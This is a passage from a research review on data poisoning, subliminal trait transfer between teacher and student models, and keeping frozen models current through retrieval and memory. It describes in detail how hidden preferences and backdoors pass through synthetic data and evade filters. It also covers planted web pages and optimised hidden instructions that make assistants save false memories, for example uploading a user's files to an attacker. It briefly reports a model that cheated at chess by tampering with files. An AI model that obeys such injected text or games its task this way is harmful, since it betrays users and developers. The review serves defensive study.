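2. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. The researchers take a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask this student to name its favourite animal, and it answers "cat" much more often than it did before.

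This probably happens because the teacher and the student start with identical weights. The instruction to love cats changes the teacher's internal activity, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. Training pushes the student to pick the same numbers, which it can do by adopting a similar internal change that also brings the love of cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises supporting evidence that adding a single fixed vector to a model's activity reproduces much of the instruction's effect, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction.

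The pattern in the numbers can be very simple. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models. In OLMo models they produced 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers must matter too. A filter that judged the lists one at a time could not have detected the frequency pattern.

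More worrying traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before this training. The students always showed these traits less strongly than their teachers. Several effects were stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens instead of only from the tokens it chose.

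### How much depends on a shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not pass between unrelated models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. If that were always true, a developer could avoid the problem by choosing a teacher from a different family. Tang and colleagues tested this by training many pairs of 160-million-parameter Pythia models that shared their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. They counted the preference as passed on if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did.

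| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred in every row, so it does not require a shared starting model. Without one, the effect was usually tiny, although one run reached 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. An OLMo student named cats 1.5% of the time before training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favored cats, and 1.7% after.

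Training on the teacher's probabilities removes much of this protection. When Tang and colleagues did that, the preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's probabilities, but those worried about the teacher would do better to train only on its finished text.

The training method may matter as well. Many of these experiments trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. They called it a fragile artefact. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that after training on 25,800 lists, a student with the smallest adapter named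 cats 87% of the time, and one with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. But they also found that training all the weights can pass on the preference if the student sees far more lists. Pretraining changes all the weights and uses much more data than any of these experiments, so developers cannot use these results to rule out the effect in pretraining.

Students trained from scratch, like SYNTH's, are better protected because they start with random weights and share nothing with their teacher. Tang and colleagues also found that copies of a model saved early in pretraining picked up little, even from teachers with strong preferences. Both results suggest that signals like these number lists pose little risk to a student trained on a teacher's text from beginning to end, though neither result comes from such a student. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text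 from a close relative, such as another model built on the same Qwen base.

### Ordinary answers that carry a preference

A preference can pass between model families much more easily when the teacher model writes ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 12B to love either Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had it give very short answers to the 52,000 everyday requests in a public dataset.

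The team then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, such as "Parliament" for the UK. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini rate each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment, and dropped any answer with a rating above zero. The answers that were left looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. A typical one converted 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

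The team fine-tuned four student models on these answers, then asked each 50 questions, such as which country it liked best. After training on the Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 84% of the time and OLMo 2 named him 74% of the time. Students trained on answers that Gemma had written without the instruction named the targets at most 2% of the time.

The strength of the effect was hard to predict. The UK data produced a rate of 44% in GPT-4.1 but 10% in OLMo 2. In later tests with smaller datasets, Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12% of the time, while Gemma 4 12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38% of the time. Transfer also worked for many of 30 other public figures, and for more of them when the student model was larger.

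### What the defences removed

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences applied to the dataset, including a baseline that removed a tenth of the answers at random. They tested six of the 11 on all four students. The table shows how often each student still named the target, averaged over the four targets.

| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 3 12B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 57% | 60% | 56% | 51% |
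| Remove answers with unusually frequent words | 56% | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| The same, compared with a clean version of the data | 60% | 61% | 48% | 43% |
| Model judge that looks for suspicious themes | 59% | 54% | 54% | 46% |
| Model judge told exactly how the attack works | 52% | 50% | 52% | 37% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 39% | 33% | 39% | 34% |

The informed judge was told the target, the method and the teacher, but it flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the answers. Paraphrasing worked best, reducing the average rate from 56% to 36%, still far above the almost-zero rate in the clean students. A word-frequency filter and a judge without that information each removed every example of a conventional backdoor, so poor design alone does not explain why the defences failed here.

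The team tried the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 mini. Four convert each request and answer into a list of numbers and look for outliers or suspicious clusters. With these defences, the student still named the target 30% to 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison, which no real defender would have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the student still named the other three targets 34% to 56% of the time.

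The judge's failure is less surprising because the team had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to clean the data, so a second pass could catch only what the first had missed. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the answers contain subtle traces of the preference, which people and model judges can often identify by reading the data. Some answers that the informed judge removed from the UK data suggest what these traces might be. For example, one list of things people forget for a party included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags".

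Such traces would explain why the preference crosses between model families when lists of numbers mostly do not. Models trained on similar web text learn similar associations, so wording that one model associates with Britain probably has the same association for another. Requests with many possible answers, such as telling a story, passed on the preference more strongly than requests with few. This fits the explanation, because open-ended requests leave a teacher more room for such wording. If the explanation is right, a stronger judge that compared many answers at once might find the poison. But a developer would first have to suspect a particular preference, since most answers that lean slightly towards Britain have nothing to do with poisoning.

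### What audits of the finished model caught

Testing the student model can reveal poisoning that readers of its training data missed. Draganov and colleagues first used Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, but it gave poisoned and unpoisoned models similar scores. Simple questions about the models' favourite things and loyalties worked better, with GPT-5 judging whether something was wrong with the answers.

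They also tested models with a backdoor version of the preference, which made them favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The table shows how often direct questions led the judge to suspect each model.

| Model | Reagan preference: judged suspicious | Reagan preference: judge mentioned Reagan | Backdoor: judged suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 0% | 10% |
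| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 30% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma 3 | 30% | 0% | 10% |

Direct questions led the judge to suspect every model with a plain preference, but the judge usually could not tell what the preference was. It also suspected the unpoisoned model 30% of the time. The questions were much less useful for detecting the backdoor. They made the judge suspicious of the Gemma student, but the judge never identified the problem as a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

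A standard capability test might also have raised suspicion. GPT-4.1 mini scored between 23% and 36% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on Gemma's poisoned answers, compared with 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers. The paper does not discuss this gap, which was smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. A developer without a clean version of the same dataset would not know what score to expect, but such a low score would still be a reason to look for a problem.

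### How far Phantom Transfer reaches

All of these results come from fine-tuning finished models on tens of thousands of examples. Nobody has shown that the same happens when synthetic text makes up part of a pretraining corpus with trillions of tokens. A student trained from scratch would first have to learn the associations that carry the preference. Later training could then weaken the preference, as clean post-training did with the openly stated preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. The test questions also favoured the attack, since a model that names the UK as its favourite country in a five-word answer may still give balanced advice about where to study.

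In the main runs, every example came from the biased teacher. When the team mixed in clean answers, the strength of the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had about as strong an effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. For simple backdoors, though, the number seems to matter more than the percentage.

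The difference makes sense if the preference is a slight bias spread across all the answers. Clean answers to similar requests lack that bias, so each one moves the student back towards neutral. Clean text without the trigger cannot do this to a backdoor. But the comparison only doubled the dataset, so it is weak evidence about a large corpus. Graf and colleagues' pretraining results also suggested that, for openly stated preferences, the amount of poison mattered more than its share of the data.

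Dilution is still the most encouraging finding for defenders. But as Draganov and colleagues point out, it requires enough clean data that the defender can trust, and a developer with plenty of it might not need the suspect teacher model.

### Choosing, auditing and mixing teachers

In the Phantom Transfer experiments, someone had to instruct the teacher model to be biased while it wrote the data. Developers who run the teacher themselves can rule this out by controlling its instructions, but some developers download a finished synthetic dataset and cannot. If the publisher also released the prompts and settings, they could regenerate part of the data and compare it with the downloaded version. Comparing word frequencies with a clean version did not help in Draganov and colleagues' tests, so it would be better to fine-tune one student model on each version and compare how the students behave.

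Having a teacher model write the training data does not help if the bias is already in the teacher's weights. A teacher that had learned the French-speaking backdoor in training passed it to students, but only when both models had the same base. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether an outsider could plant web pages that give a teacher a broad preference, which the teacher then passes to a student from another model family. Both steps seem possible, but the effect could fade at each.

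Questioning a teacher model before using it is worthwhile but does not fully show what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed the same love of bears in different ways. Teachers trained on first-person documents had a stronger preference for bears than those trained on third-person documents, but passed on less of it. They conclude that a developer needs to examine the teacher's training data as well as its stated preferences. Few developers can do this, because the training data for most teachers is unpublished.

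The choice of teacher can still reduce the risk. A teacher from a different model family than the student, used only for its finished text, should pass on little of the kind of signal found in the number lists. Safety training in the teacher may also help. GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it would not play an admirer of Stalin. But it did produce effective datasets favoring Reagan and the UK, so safety training protects only against attitudes that the developer has trained the teacher to reject.

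Because traits transfer strongly between related models, developers could also check a teacher's text by fine-tuning a copy of the teacher's base model on a sample of it and looking for new preferences. If the base model's weights are available, this should be a more sensitive test than training the intended student, although none of these teams tried it as an audit. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify what a student has acquired from the changes in its weights, without seeing the training data. That method would need testing on subtler traits than a preference for one thing.

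The effect of mixing teachers is less clear. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that came half from Gemma 3 and half from GPT-4.1, and it named the UK 44% of the time, Reagan 22% and Catholicism 44%. But both teachers had been instructed to love the target, so this shows only that mixing two teachers with the same bias does not remove it. If only one of five teachers had the bias, its answers would make up a fifth of the data, and the dilution results suggest that the effect would be weaker.

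Using more teachers could increase the risk of backdoors. If a few hundred examples are enough to plant one, a single bad teacher can supply them no matter how many good teachers contribute, and each added teacher could be a bad one. If each teacher independently had a 5% chance of writing backdoored text, a group of ten would have about a 40% chance of including at least one that did. A developer therefore has reason to use many teachers if the main worry is slanted opinions, but to use a few and examine them closely if it is backdoors.

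## Keeping a frozen model up to date through its context

In-context updating, which supplies new text in a model's input without changing its weights, works well for a recent fact that fits on a page or two. It seems less suited to teaching a whole field or a new skill.

### How a model uses new text

At each token of its input, a language model calculates long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A mechanism called attention lets the calculations at later tokens use those at earlier ones. If the input includes a rule about two months' notice and then a question about notice, attention can carry "two months" forward to the point where the model writes its answer. The weights control this process but do not change, so the next user's conversation starts from the same model.

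In-context updating has several forms, which differ mainly in who or what selects the text. With a long prompt, a user or developer supplies whole documents. With retrieval, software searches a store that the developer maintains and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. With live search, the model sends queries to a search engine and reads pages that nobody has vetted. With saved memory, the system writes notes in one session and adds them to the context in later sessions.

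### A January model and a June law

Suppose a developer freezes a model's training data in January. In June, parliament passes a law that raises the notice a landlord must give from one month to two. It applies from 1 September and exempts lodgers. In October, a tenant asks the model how much notice a landlord has to give. If the model relied only on its training data, it would answer one month.

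With retrieval, the new rule reaches the tenant in five steps:

1. The government publishes the law, and the developer adds the official text to the store.
2. Software splits the text into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
3. When the tenant asks the question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers.
4. The software puts those passages into the prompt, along with the question and the date.
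5. The model works out which rule applies and answers, ideally citing the section.

Several things can go wrong. The search might return the section with the new notice period but miss the exemption for lodgers. The store might still contain the old law, which matches the question just as well. The model might overlook the passage and answer from memory. Putting the whole law in the prompt avoids the first problem but gives the model more to process. A live search might find the law before the developer has added it to the store, but it might also return a blog post that gets the date wrong. If the model decides when to search, it might fail to search when its knowledge is out of date.

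Current models have the same gap. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a knowledge cutoff of April 2026 and was released on 3 September. A law passed that June was therefore missing from the model at release.

### The Deep Ignorance open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for their Deep Ignorance models, then tested directly whether the models could use knowledge that the data lacked. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the filtered subject. They asked for questions that an expert could answer without the paper, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions both "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

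The paper charts the scores without giving exact figures. The filtered models did little better than guessing in the closed-book test. In the open-book test, they scored slightly below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best performance may come from combining a passage with knowledge already in the weights.

This is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep a clean model up to date. The models could still use text about a subject left out of their training, even though, according to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, they had no post-training and do not follow instructions. But the test was easy. Every prompt contained the right abstract and nothing misleading or contradictory, and the questions required little beyond finding the answer. The filter had also left plenty of general biology in the training data, so the models already knew much of the vocabulary.

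The same result is a failure for a developer who filtered the subject out to prevent misuse, because anyone who supplies the text can bring the knowledge back. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of a subject, stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no model withstood fine-tuning on the subject combined with an open-book prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text could also read it without a model. They also suggest that a developer who controls access to a model could make use of the weakness by offering a database of sensitive material only to trusted users.

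### Learning from context and from fine-tuning

Instead of supplying a document in the prompt, developers can fine-tune the model on it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by teaching invented facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description. For example, a sentence named Daphne Barrington and then the film she directed. In the test, the model was given the description and had to choose the correct name from four.

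With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model scored nearly 100%. After fine-tuning, it scored almost zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose names that had come after descriptions in training. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on "The June law requires two months' notice" might fail when asked which law requires two months' notice.

In-context learning had a smaller advantage in the other tests. One used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. The team put only an eighth of the articles in the prompt, partly because longer inputs caused interference, and the model still did moderately better than after fine-tuning. But in-context learning helped very little with categories for which the data gave only one fact. Preliminary tests of a new skill required the model to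 apply an invented procedure to mathematical expressions. In-context learning did better there too, especially when there were few examples.

The team improved fine-tuning by putting the training data in a model's context, having the model write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, and adding these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity test and better on many of the other tests.

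*New News* (2025) reports a similar gap between fine-tuning on news and reading it in context. The most effective remedy it tested was training the model on questions and answers about the news that the model had written itself. But putting the news before each question and answer during training almost completely prevented learning, presumably because the model could take the answers from the text without storing them.

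A theoretical paper, *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), helps explain why neither method is always better. The gain from context is limited by the information in the examples that fit in the model's window, the maximum length of its input. The gain from fine-tuning is limited by the information in all the examples or by how much the changed weights can store, whichever is smaller. If those weights can store too little, fine-tuning will never match putting the examples in context, however much data the model trains on. Fine-tuning can do better when the useful material doesn't all fit in the window.

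### Learning from a document, and disagreeing with it

Applying an unfamiliar legal code is much harder than answering from an abstract. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten leading models of the time on 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts that contained new knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country, new programming languages and product manuals. Experts had invented the material, altered real material, or chosen something obscure or recent. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the context, one model solved less than 1%, so nearly all the successes depended on the context.

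The low scores partly reflect strict marking. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item on a checklist, and the checklists averaged 16.6 items. A model that satisfied each item independently 92% of the time would pass only about a quarter of tasks with checklists of that length. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra, so its results are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

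Some of the altered contexts contradicted what the models had learned in training, and the models were supposed to follow the context. Models often failed to use the context. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the context and 61.5% misapplied it, with many doing both. Weaker models tended to ignore more. These figures cover all the contexts, not just those that contradicted training, so they do not show how often models failed because they relied on what they had learned in training.

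Training may affect how a model handles conflicts between its stored knowledge and the knowledge supplied in its context. *It's All Training* reports that removing the step-by-step reasoning from SYNTH, the corpus written entirely by models, raised a small model's score by 3.9 points on ConflictQA, a set of questions built around such conflicts. SYNTH's reasoning is written as if from memory, so it may have taught the model to rely too much on memory, though this evidence comes from only one model and one test.

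Two supplied texts can also contradict each other, for example when a document store holds both the old tenancy law and the new one. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested how well five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters could find a value in their input. Adding a single statement that gave a conflicting value multiplied the loss, a measure of error, by 9 to 110. A developer could avoid much of this by removing repealed laws from the store or labelling each passage with the dates when it applied.

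### Longer inputs

Irrelevant text did much less harm in the same experiment. Four of the five models stayed at least 97% accurate with up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler, and one of them did so with up to 32,000. The share of attention that reached the relevant passage explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while input length explained 2% to 8%.

Longer inputs seem to impair a model's ability to reason from a passage more than its ability to find the passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with essays inserted between the evidence and the question. Even when a model could retrieve all the evidence correctly, it sometimes failed problems that it could solve without the essays. On CL-bench, every model solved fewer tasks as inputs grew longer.

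The best models have improved quickly at finding information in long inputs. OpenAI's eight-needle test requires a model to find the right one of eight similar items in a long text. GPT-5.4's score fell from 97.3% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to a million, and GPT-5.5's fell from 98.1% to 74.0%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by CodingFleet. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at the longer length, according to Willison. That nearly solves this retrieval problem, but a model that finds the right section of a law may still apply it wrongly.

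*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that during long searches, four leading models often gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their context windows were full, even on fairly easy questions. Methods that kept the context shorter helped by getting the models to keep searching.

Longer inputs also cost more. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by Opper, which sells access to models, lists a price of $10 per million tokens of new input and $1 per million for input that the system has already processed and saved. At those rates, a 20,000-token law costs 20 cents to read the first time and 2 cents for each later question that reuses the saved calculations. Retrieving a 1,000-token section instead costs 1 cent. Filling a million-token window costs $10 the first time and $1 for each later question that reuses the same input. Fine-tuning has a larger initial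 cost, but the developer does not pay again for the model to read the same facts.

### Notes that go out of date

Saved memory shortens the context by keeping only part of what the model has seen. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests this with six sequences of related tasks, such as answering questions about a database whose structure changes over time. It measures gain, the improvement over the same system when its memory is wiped after every task. The table shows four ways of giving GPT-5.4 a memory, with scores from Snorkel AI's public *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard.

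| What the system keeps | Average reward | Average gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work, in the context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| Entries in a memory store (Mem0) | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 |
| Notes in a notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 |
| A growing set of lessons (ACE) | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 |

Keeping earlier work in the context gave the best results. Mem0 had a larger gain but a lower reward, presumably because it started from a lower baseline. The best gain of any system in the original paper was 25.4%. *Continual Learning Bench* attributes some of the failures to false generalisations or outdated beliefs in the memories. A note saved in May about one month's notice could cause the same problem in October.

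### What reading may not supply

A short passage is enough to answer the tenant because the January model has already learned what landlords, statutes and notice periods are. Advising on a disputed eviction also takes judgment. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of tasks that required finding and applying written legal rules. All the models did worse on legal advice, which required weighing evidence and judging a complicated situation, and for Qwen 3 Max the gap was more than 25 points. On tasks that required working out rules from experimental data or simulations, the models' average success rate was only 11.8%.

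Background knowledge is hard to retrieve piece by piece, partly because a model unfamiliar with a field may not search for the right things. When Pleias adapted its 594-million-parameter SYNTH model to telecommunications, another model graded its answers to 50 questions on a scale of 0 to 100. The score rose from 27.8 to 58.7 after training on material derived from Wikipedia, and to 67.8 when the training also covered industry standards. Those standards contained about 90 million tokens, roughly 90 times the capacity of a million-token context window. Pleias did not test the original model with relevant passages in its prompt, so the results do not show that retrieval would have failed.

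Practice may be harder to replace with context. The same SYNTH model made no tool calls before Pleias trained it to use tools, even though the test prompt described the available tools. After further training, it scored 53.1%. A larger model with broader training might have been able to use the tools from the descriptions alone.

### Continued training or vetted updates

Continued training makes the most sense when many users need the same large body of knowledge. The developer pays for the training once, the model can draw on the whole field without first retrieving the right page, and the training can include practice. But every round of training needs vetted data and fresh testing. Dou and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may cause a model to lose knowledge it already had.

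Frozen weights with vetted updates suit facts that change often and fit in short documents. An update takes effect as soon as the document enters the store, and removing the document reverses it. If an answer is wrong, the developer can check which passages the model received. Vetting can also be manageable, since a reviewer reading 250 words a minute could read a 20,000-token law in about an hour. With live search, by contrast, the model receives pages that no reviewer has seen.

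A developer could put new documents in the store first and train on them only after several months. This would give users and reviewers time to find mistakes while they could still be corrected just by deleting the document.

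## Poisoned text in the context of a cleanly trained model

Giving a cleanly trained model new information through its context exposes it to false claims again and adds the risk of hidden instructions, but it does not bring back backdoors. The model can repeat a false claim it reads on a page, but a backdoor trigger there has no special effect because the model never learned to respond to it.

### False facts in retrieved pages

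Early research looked at document stores to which an attacker could add text. In 2024, for example, Zou and colleagues published PoisonedRAG, an attack on such stores. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) explain in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that this kind of attack succeeds only if the search retrieves the planted document and the document then changes the model's answer. One way to get the document retrieved is to include the expected question in it.

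RAGPart and RAGMask are defences that work during the search. RAGPart splits each stored document into *N* fragments and converts each fragment into a list of numbers, as retrieval software normally does with whole passages. It averages these lists over every possible group of *k* fragments, searches with each grouping, and keeps the documents that come up most often. Text planted to attract a question may fill only one or two fragments, so averaging dilutes it. Suppose a group counts as poisoned only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. The number of poisoned groups is then

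C(*N*, *k*) − C(*N* − *p*, *k*) − *p* × C(*N* − *p*, *k* − 1)

where *p* is the number of poisoned fragments and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The defence holds if this is less than half of all the groups. Five fragments taken three at a time make ten groups. Two poisoned fragments would spoil three of them, but three would spoil seven, and the guarantee would be lost.

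RAGMask hides one short stretch of a document at a time and measures how much this reduces the document's similarity to the question. It deletes any stretch that makes a large difference and ranks the documents again. In tests on collections of 57,638 and about 2.7 million documents, both defences reduced the success of all four attacks. A filter for improbable text caught some attacks but missed poisoned documents that contained the question, because these were more predictable than clean documents.

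In these tests, the attacker had disguised irrelevant documents as relevant. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can stop a document that is plainly relevant and false, such as one stating that the capital of France is Berlin. Such a document gets through because the search only measures whether a passage is about the question.

Live search is easier to attack, because anyone can publish a page and wait for a model to find it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 harmless falsehoods for *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, all on subjects with little or no reliable coverage. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one page about each, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. The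 rate was 42.3% for pages on an established website or submitted to Google for indexing, which implies that pages left for search engines to discover almost never appeared. The models gave a warning with only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used, and sceptical questions helped only slightly.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten live AI search services by using ordinary accounts to post articles on websites that the services already cited often. Within a week, eight of the ten had cited an article about an invented concept. The table shows how each service answered from the day it first cited an article on that subject, so it omits services that never did.

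| Subject of the articles | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| An opinion on a subject people already discussed | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Across all the services over the week, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The opinion articles probably did worst because they had to compete with existing pages. This is a problem for in-context updating, which is most useful for facts that few people have written about yet, where planted articles would have less competition.

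An agent that plans its own research can follow one planted page to the next. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an offline test with invented products, in which the best product led on three of four buying criteria. The planted pages promoted another product using an invented performance measure. In one run, the model Kimi K3 came across the measure in its first round of searches, searched for it by name in the second, and read a planted laboratory report. It then ranked the promoted product first, although that product led on none of the four criteria. The pages contained no instructions to the AI, so a prompt-injection filter would have found nothing.

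### False death reports in DuckDuckGo's summaries

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summaries falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit group that tries to feed misinformation to AI models had been posting such claims. One post gave the date of death as 7 June, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the false summary on 25 June.

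Live retrieval was almost certainly responsible, although neither article says so outright. DuckDuckGo's AI tool uses models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Training could be the cause only if one of those companies had collected the posts, trained on them and released the new model in less than three weeks. AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" the claim, but gives no evidence of training. It also reports that the summary appears to have been corrected, and a search result is much easier to correct than a model's weights.

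There was plenty of accurate reporting about Trump, so accurate coverage does not always protect a model. Dellinger blames both the posts and the AI's tendency to invent connections when combining sources.

Such errors can have serious consequences. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated Google AI summaries to convince women he was an American football player. The man and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims.

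### Hidden instructions in documents

Prompt injection requires the model to follow instructions in a document rather than accept its claims. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured one form of this in *Hidden in Memory*. They added text to news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to try to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. The user's request involved the document but did not ask the assistant to save the memory.

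The table shows how often six models saved a false memory about the user's preferences or beliefs. The simple attack used a fixed format from earlier work. In the optimised attack, another model repeatedly rewrote the hidden text to find wording that worked. In the last column, the assistant had a system prompt designed to resist the attack, and the attacker had optimised the text against that prompt.

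| Model | Simple attack | Optimised attack | Optimised attack, with defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 25.2% |

GPT-5.5's rate rose from 4.2% to 99.8%, so a low rate against a simple attack is poor evidence of safety. The rate also depended on the instruction. When the false memory was meant to make an agent take a harmful action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 6.5% of tests, while the other models saved it in 67% to 97%.

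The software around a model also affects these rates. GPT-5.5 obeyed almost every time in a setup that imitated ChatGPT, but less often in setups that imitated Claude's and Gemini's products. The setups differed in how they displayed documents and described the memory tool. The models tested date from spring 2026, and newer ones may have quite different rates.

### Examples that change behaviour more broadly

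In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt could cause emergent misalignment (the spread of bad behaviour from one subject to others) without changing the model's weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined when this happens.

In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then answered 64 questions, many of them on unrelated subjects. The advice appeared either as a series of answered questions, with the new question last, or as excerpts from documents. The model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time with the excerpts, and 30 to 32 percentage points more often with the answered questions. For example, when a user felt isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off the user's social support if the advice had appeared as answered questions.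 With the excerpts, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

Asking the model to continue in the style of the excerpts raised the rate from 0% to 68.0% when the excerpts contained bad financial advice, but had no effect when they contained safe advice. The increase therefore required both bad examples and a request to continue in their style.

Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. The effect was also weak under normal retrieval conditions. In a test where 26% of the retrieved passages on finance and 46% of those on sport were harmful, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sport questions. When the prompt presented the passages as behaviour to continue, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%.

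These results are fairly reassuring for in-context updating, because retrieved pages normally enter a prompt as evidence. Systems that fill the prompt with worked examples or old conversations are more vulnerable to poisoning, since those are meant to guide the model's next answer.

### False entries in a saved memory

A false memory can outlast the document that caused it. Pulipaka and colleagues placed false memories among genuine ones, then started new conversations without the original document. The system retrieved the false memory 90% to 98% of the time when the new conversation was about a related subject, and 3% to 18% of the time when the subject was unrelated.

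Once retrieved, a memory changed the model's behavior in 42% to 85% of ordinary conversations and 60% to 89% of agent tasks on related subjects, depending on the model. The full attack, from reading the document to acting on the memory, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of related agent tasks. One example is a memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. An agent that acts on it could send the attacker private files weeks later, and might appear to be following the user's wishes.

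The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of several live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their own tests, this shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

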